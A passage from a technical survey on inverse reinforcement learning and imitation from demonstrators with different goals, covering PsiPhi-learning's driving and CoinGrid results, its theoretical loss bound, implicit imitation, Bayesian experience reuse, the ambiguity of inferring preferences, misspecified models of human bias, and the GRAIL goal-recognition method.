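The roundabout comes closest to the problem of different destinations, because the other cars leave at the first or second exit and the learner has to take the third. However, the published figures measure how well the method inferred the other drivers' rewards, not how well the learner drove. An agent trained on the rewards inferred in steps 1 and 2 earned 92% as much as one trained on the true rewards, compared with 85% for SQIL, 81% for cloning and 77% for GAIL. In FruitBot, the method scored only 35% on the same test, about the same as cloning and SQIL.

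PsiPhi-learning also predicted about 95% of the other drivers' actions in held-out recordings of the roundabout, compared with just over 80% for cloning. Without the learner's own driving experience, the method did no better than cloning. Experience of its own tasks apparently improved the shared features, which in turn improved its predictions of the other drivers.

Filos and colleagues tested how quickly the learner could change goals in CoinGrid, a small grid with coloured coins. The demonstrators collected either red or green coins. The learner then received new combinations of likes and dislikes. The table shows the learner's average score, out of a maximum of 1.0, with no practice on the new task and after one practice episode.

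| New task | SQIL, no practice | PsiPhi, no practice | SQIL, one episode | PsiPhi, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect red, avoid green | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect green, avoid red | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid both | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

SQIL also reached 1.0 on every task, but only after 100 episodes. PsiPhi-learning probably did better even without practice because it refits its preferences at every step, so even the first few coins affect its behaviour. The features it had learned corresponded closely to the coins' colours, which made the new tasks easy to express, but what matters on a real road can't be reduced to such a short list.

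The method would have other problems in real traffic. Like the main version of MA-BC, it needs to know which driver is which. It also trains separate successor features for each driver, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of drivers. On a motorway, the learner may pass thousands of drivers and observe each for a few seconds. Filos and colleagues suggest using a single network for all drivers, but leave it to future work. They also leave out strategic situations, such as a driver changing his behaviour because the learner is watching.

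### How much the theory promises

Filos and colleagues proved a limit on how much the learner can lose by relying on demonstrators before it has practised a new task. Let wⱼ be the preferences of the demonstrator closest to the learner, δ_r the largest error in the rewards that the features can represent, and δ_Ψ the largest error in the successor features. If φ_max is the greatest possible length of the feature vector, then

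loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w‖δ_Ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ) ]

The learner does nearly as well as possible if at least one demonstrator has nearly the same objective as the learner and the estimates are accurate. The proof assumes that each demonstrator acts optimally for his own reward.

The theorem's bound is weak unless the learner's preferences closely match a demonstrator's. Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. A learner with preferences (0.3, 0.7) can earn at most 10. If the closest demonstrator has preferences (0.2, 0.8) and there are no errors, the bound on the learner's loss is 4. If the closest demonstrator has preferences (0.7, 0.3), the bound is 16, which is more than the learner could possibly lose. An error of 0.01 in the rewards adds 2.4 to the bound. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

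No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend PsiPhi-learning directly, although *SR-Reward* (2025) cites it. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), successor features date back to Dayan's 1993 work, and Barreto and colleagues developed them in 2017 for tasks that share an environment but differ in their rewards.

Successor features are now in use on much larger problems. *CrossBFM* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots with different bodies, relies on the same separation between how a policy moves and how much reward it collects, so engineers can evaluate a policy under any reward without retraining it. *BeJEPA* (2026) represents both the robot's current state and its target as lists of numbers and rewards the robot for making them similar, so changing the target changes the goal. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy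 Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit on how much a policy can lose on a new task, which depends on the errors in the successor features. These projects develop the part of PsiPhi-learning that evaluates behaviour under a new goal, but not the part that infers what other agents want.

### Learning the roads and ignoring the reasons

A learner may not need to infer what other drivers want. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011; first published in 2003) describes a learner that takes only knowledge of the environment from another agent, called the mentor. The learner knows its own reward for every state in advance but doesn't know where its actions lead. It sees the mentor move from one state to another, but not which action the mentor took, and counts how often each move occurs.

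If P_m(s, t) is the estimated probability that the mentor moves from state *s* to state *t*, the learner values its own position as

V(s) = R(s) + γ × the larger of
- the best result it expects from its own actions
- the sum over *t* of P_m(s, t) V(t)

The mentor's move is one more option, and the learner values it by its own reward R. Suppose one neighbouring state is worth 10 to the learner and three others are worth nothing. The learner has never acted here, so it assumes that any action leads to each neighbour equally often, for an average value of 2.5. It has seen the mentor go to the valuable state in nine trips out of ten, for an average of 9. After discounting by γ = 0.9, the mentor's option is worth 8.1 and the learner's own is worth 2.25. The learner now knows that the valuable state is within reach and has a reason to go there. If the mentor usually went somewhere worthless instead,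 the mentor's option would have the lower value and the formula would not use it.

An estimate from a single observation could mislead the learner for a long time, because the learner can't control where the mentor goes next. Price and Boutilier therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each option's value before comparing them. If the mentor's option is worth 8 with a penalty of 6, and the learner's own is worth 6 with a penalty of 1, the learner relies on its own experience.

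The learner copies a move without knowing the mentor's action by picking its own action with the most similar results. This works only if the learner has the same abilities as the mentor. Price and Boutilier also describe a version for agents with different abilities, in which the learner tests whether it can reproduce a move. Both versions sped up learning in simulated navigation problems.

This approach doesn't require the learner to infer anyone's goals, and a mentor with a different goal can still be useful. A driver on his way to the airport shows the learner every road he uses, including the one that passes the learner's own destination. Closer goals help mainly because the mentor spends more time in places that matter to the learner. But the theory assumes that the agents never get in each other's way, as if two robots could occupy the same spot. Cars can't do this, and whether a driver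 brakes often depends on who is in front of him.

### Ranking demonstrators by relevance

A learner can also infer what each demonstrator wants and learn mainly from those whose goals are similar to its own. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) assumes, as Filos and colleagues do, that rewards combine shared features with individual preferences. But its demonstrations include the rewards, so the demonstrators' preferences are much easier to estimate.

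The learner looks for a mixture of demonstrators whose average preferences match its own. It chooses shares aᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

‖w − (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …)‖² + a₁²u₁ + a₂²u₂ + …

where uᵢ measures how uncertain the learner is about demonstrator *i*'s preferences. Suppose the learner's preferences are (0.3, 0.7) and two demonstrators have preferences (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). If the learner is certain of both, it gives them shares of 14% and 86%, which reproduce its own preferences exactly. If its uncertainty about the second demonstrator is 0.5, the shares become 43% and 57%, because the learner no longer relies so heavily on someone it may have misjudged.

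The learner then trains on recordings drawn in these proportions and gradually replaces them with its own experience, so it can eventually do better than any demonstrator.

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested this on a simulated company with a factory and six warehouses, where the cheapest delivery routes differed between scenarios. When the learner's scenario matched one of the demonstrators', the learner did about as well as it did with that demonstrator alone. In a new scenario that resembled two of the old ones, it gave those two roughly equal weight and did substantially better than with recordings from only the second or only the third scenario. These results come from five runs.

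A learner that ranks other drivers by how similar their preferences are to its own could ignore the driver going to the airport, since he wants something quite different. PsiPhi-learning can still use his behavior, because it estimates how much reward the learner would get by following his route. The same estimate lets it reject a driver who has similar preferences but drives badly.

### Different reasons for the same turn

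Inferring goals from behaviour has limits that no amount of data removes. Some of them are harmless. Filos and colleagues proved that the reward their algorithm recovers for a driver is

r/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)

where *r* is his true reward, ν is how randomly he chooses, and F is an arbitrary function of the state. Over a whole trip, the discounted F terms cancel except for the first, F(s₀), which is fixed before the driver does anything. Dividing by ν changes the size of every reward equally. The best policy is therefore the same under the recovered reward as under the true one, as long as the driver really does choose in the way the algorithm assumes.

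Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much more serious. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 88% of the time and right the other 12%.

| What the driver wants | How he chooses | Turns left | What a perfect helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, by 2 units | Usually takes the better option | 88% | Turn left |
| Left, by 20 units | The same way, with ten times the randomness | 88% | Turn left |
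| Right, by 2 units | Usually takes the worse option | 88% | Turn right |
| Neither | Turns left out of habit | 88% | Either |

The explanations fit the recordings equally well. The first two differ only in how much the driver cares, which matters if the helper has to weigh a left turn against something else, while under the third he wants the opposite.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. In the table, "usually takes the worse option" is the same formula as "usually takes the better option" with a minus sign, so the third explanation is hardly any more complicated. People reject it because of what they already know about drivers, and a learner has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the recorded actions.

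*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the whole set of rewards that could explain the behaviour. This reflects the ambiguity more accurately than picking one reward, but a learner that has to act still needs some way to choose actions when several rewards remain possible.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe what can happen when the assumed model of a person is reasonable but wrong. They give three kinds of error:

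- Misjudging what the person knows. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that he knew the opening hours, it may conclude that he wanted a walk.
- Misjudging what the person can do. If the learner believes that an action was available when it wasn't, it may infer that the person strongly dislikes it. A lorry driver who avoids a low bridge could seem to hate the street beyond it.
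- Missing a long-term plan. A student who works every night may seem to enjoy studying, when what he wants is to pass an exam.

They tested a mistake of this kind with a simulated person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model treated her choices as rational apart from some random noise. After six days of delay, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. Another model allowed for her giving too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, as procrastinators do, and it never made that conclusion highly probable.

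The first model revised its estimate of how much Alice cared when she finished the task on the last day, but only by treating her whole record as very noisy. The new estimate was little higher than the one it had started with. A learner using that model would have stopped helping her with the task just when she needed it.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct inference either. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring work predicts his behaviour correctly on 99% of days. One with the right goal but small errors in how he pursues it could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, such as the one for day 100, but someone has to work out which those are.

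Traffic is a poor source of evidence about drivers' plans because a learner usually sees each driver only briefly. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people, unlike long records of the same person, make it hard to tell different plans from different stages of the same plan. The driver of a car waiting at the side of the road may have arrived, be lost, or be about to collect a passenger. PsiPhi-learning is less vulnerable to this ambiguity than methods that adopt the inferred goal, because it mainly needs information about where each driver goes. But it learns successor features by explaining drivers' choices, so a wrong model of those choices can still distort its estimates.

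### Recognising the goals of biased agents

If the learner has examples of people pursuing each goal, it can learn their biases from the examples without a theory of those biases. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one imitation policy for each possible goal. When the learner sees the beginning of a new trip, it compares the observed actions with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

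Their example is someone who leaves home either for a grocery shop to the north-east or for work to the south-east. Two equally short routes lead to the shop, but the person likes to go north first, through a park. A model that assumes only that people take a shortest route can't tell the two goals apart when it sees this person set off to the east. Suppose, however, that he starts east on 5% of his trips to the shop and 50% of his trips to work, and that he goes to both equally often. The probability that he is going to work is then

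0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 91%

Elhadad and colleagues tested a similar preference in a small grid with two goals, showing the system only the first 20% to 40% of each trip. All three versions of GRAIL, which used different imitation methods, identified the goal every time. A comparison method that learned the best route to each goal by reinforcement learning had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect and both missed goals and false identifications lower the score.

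The advantage depends on the bias. The next table shows F1 scores with six possible goals when 30% of the trip was visible. Optimal agents took the shortest path, and clumsy ones made needless turns.

| Method | Clumsy agents | Optimal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GRAIL with behavioural cloning | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GRAIL with GAIL | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Cloning was best at recognising the clumsy agents but worst at recognising the optimal ones. GAIL is the safer choice for a system that doesn't know which kind of agent it will meet.

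GRAIL avoids the ambiguity in the table of left turns because someone has already sorted its training examples by goal. It also needs a complete list of possible goals. Elhadad and colleagues produced the biases with scripts and added noise, so the results may not carry over to real people.

A roundabout might be a good place to try learning from drivers with other destinations. It has few exits, and drivers show which one they wanted when they leave, so a learner could label its own examples a few seconds later. It would still have to allow for drivers who missed their exit.
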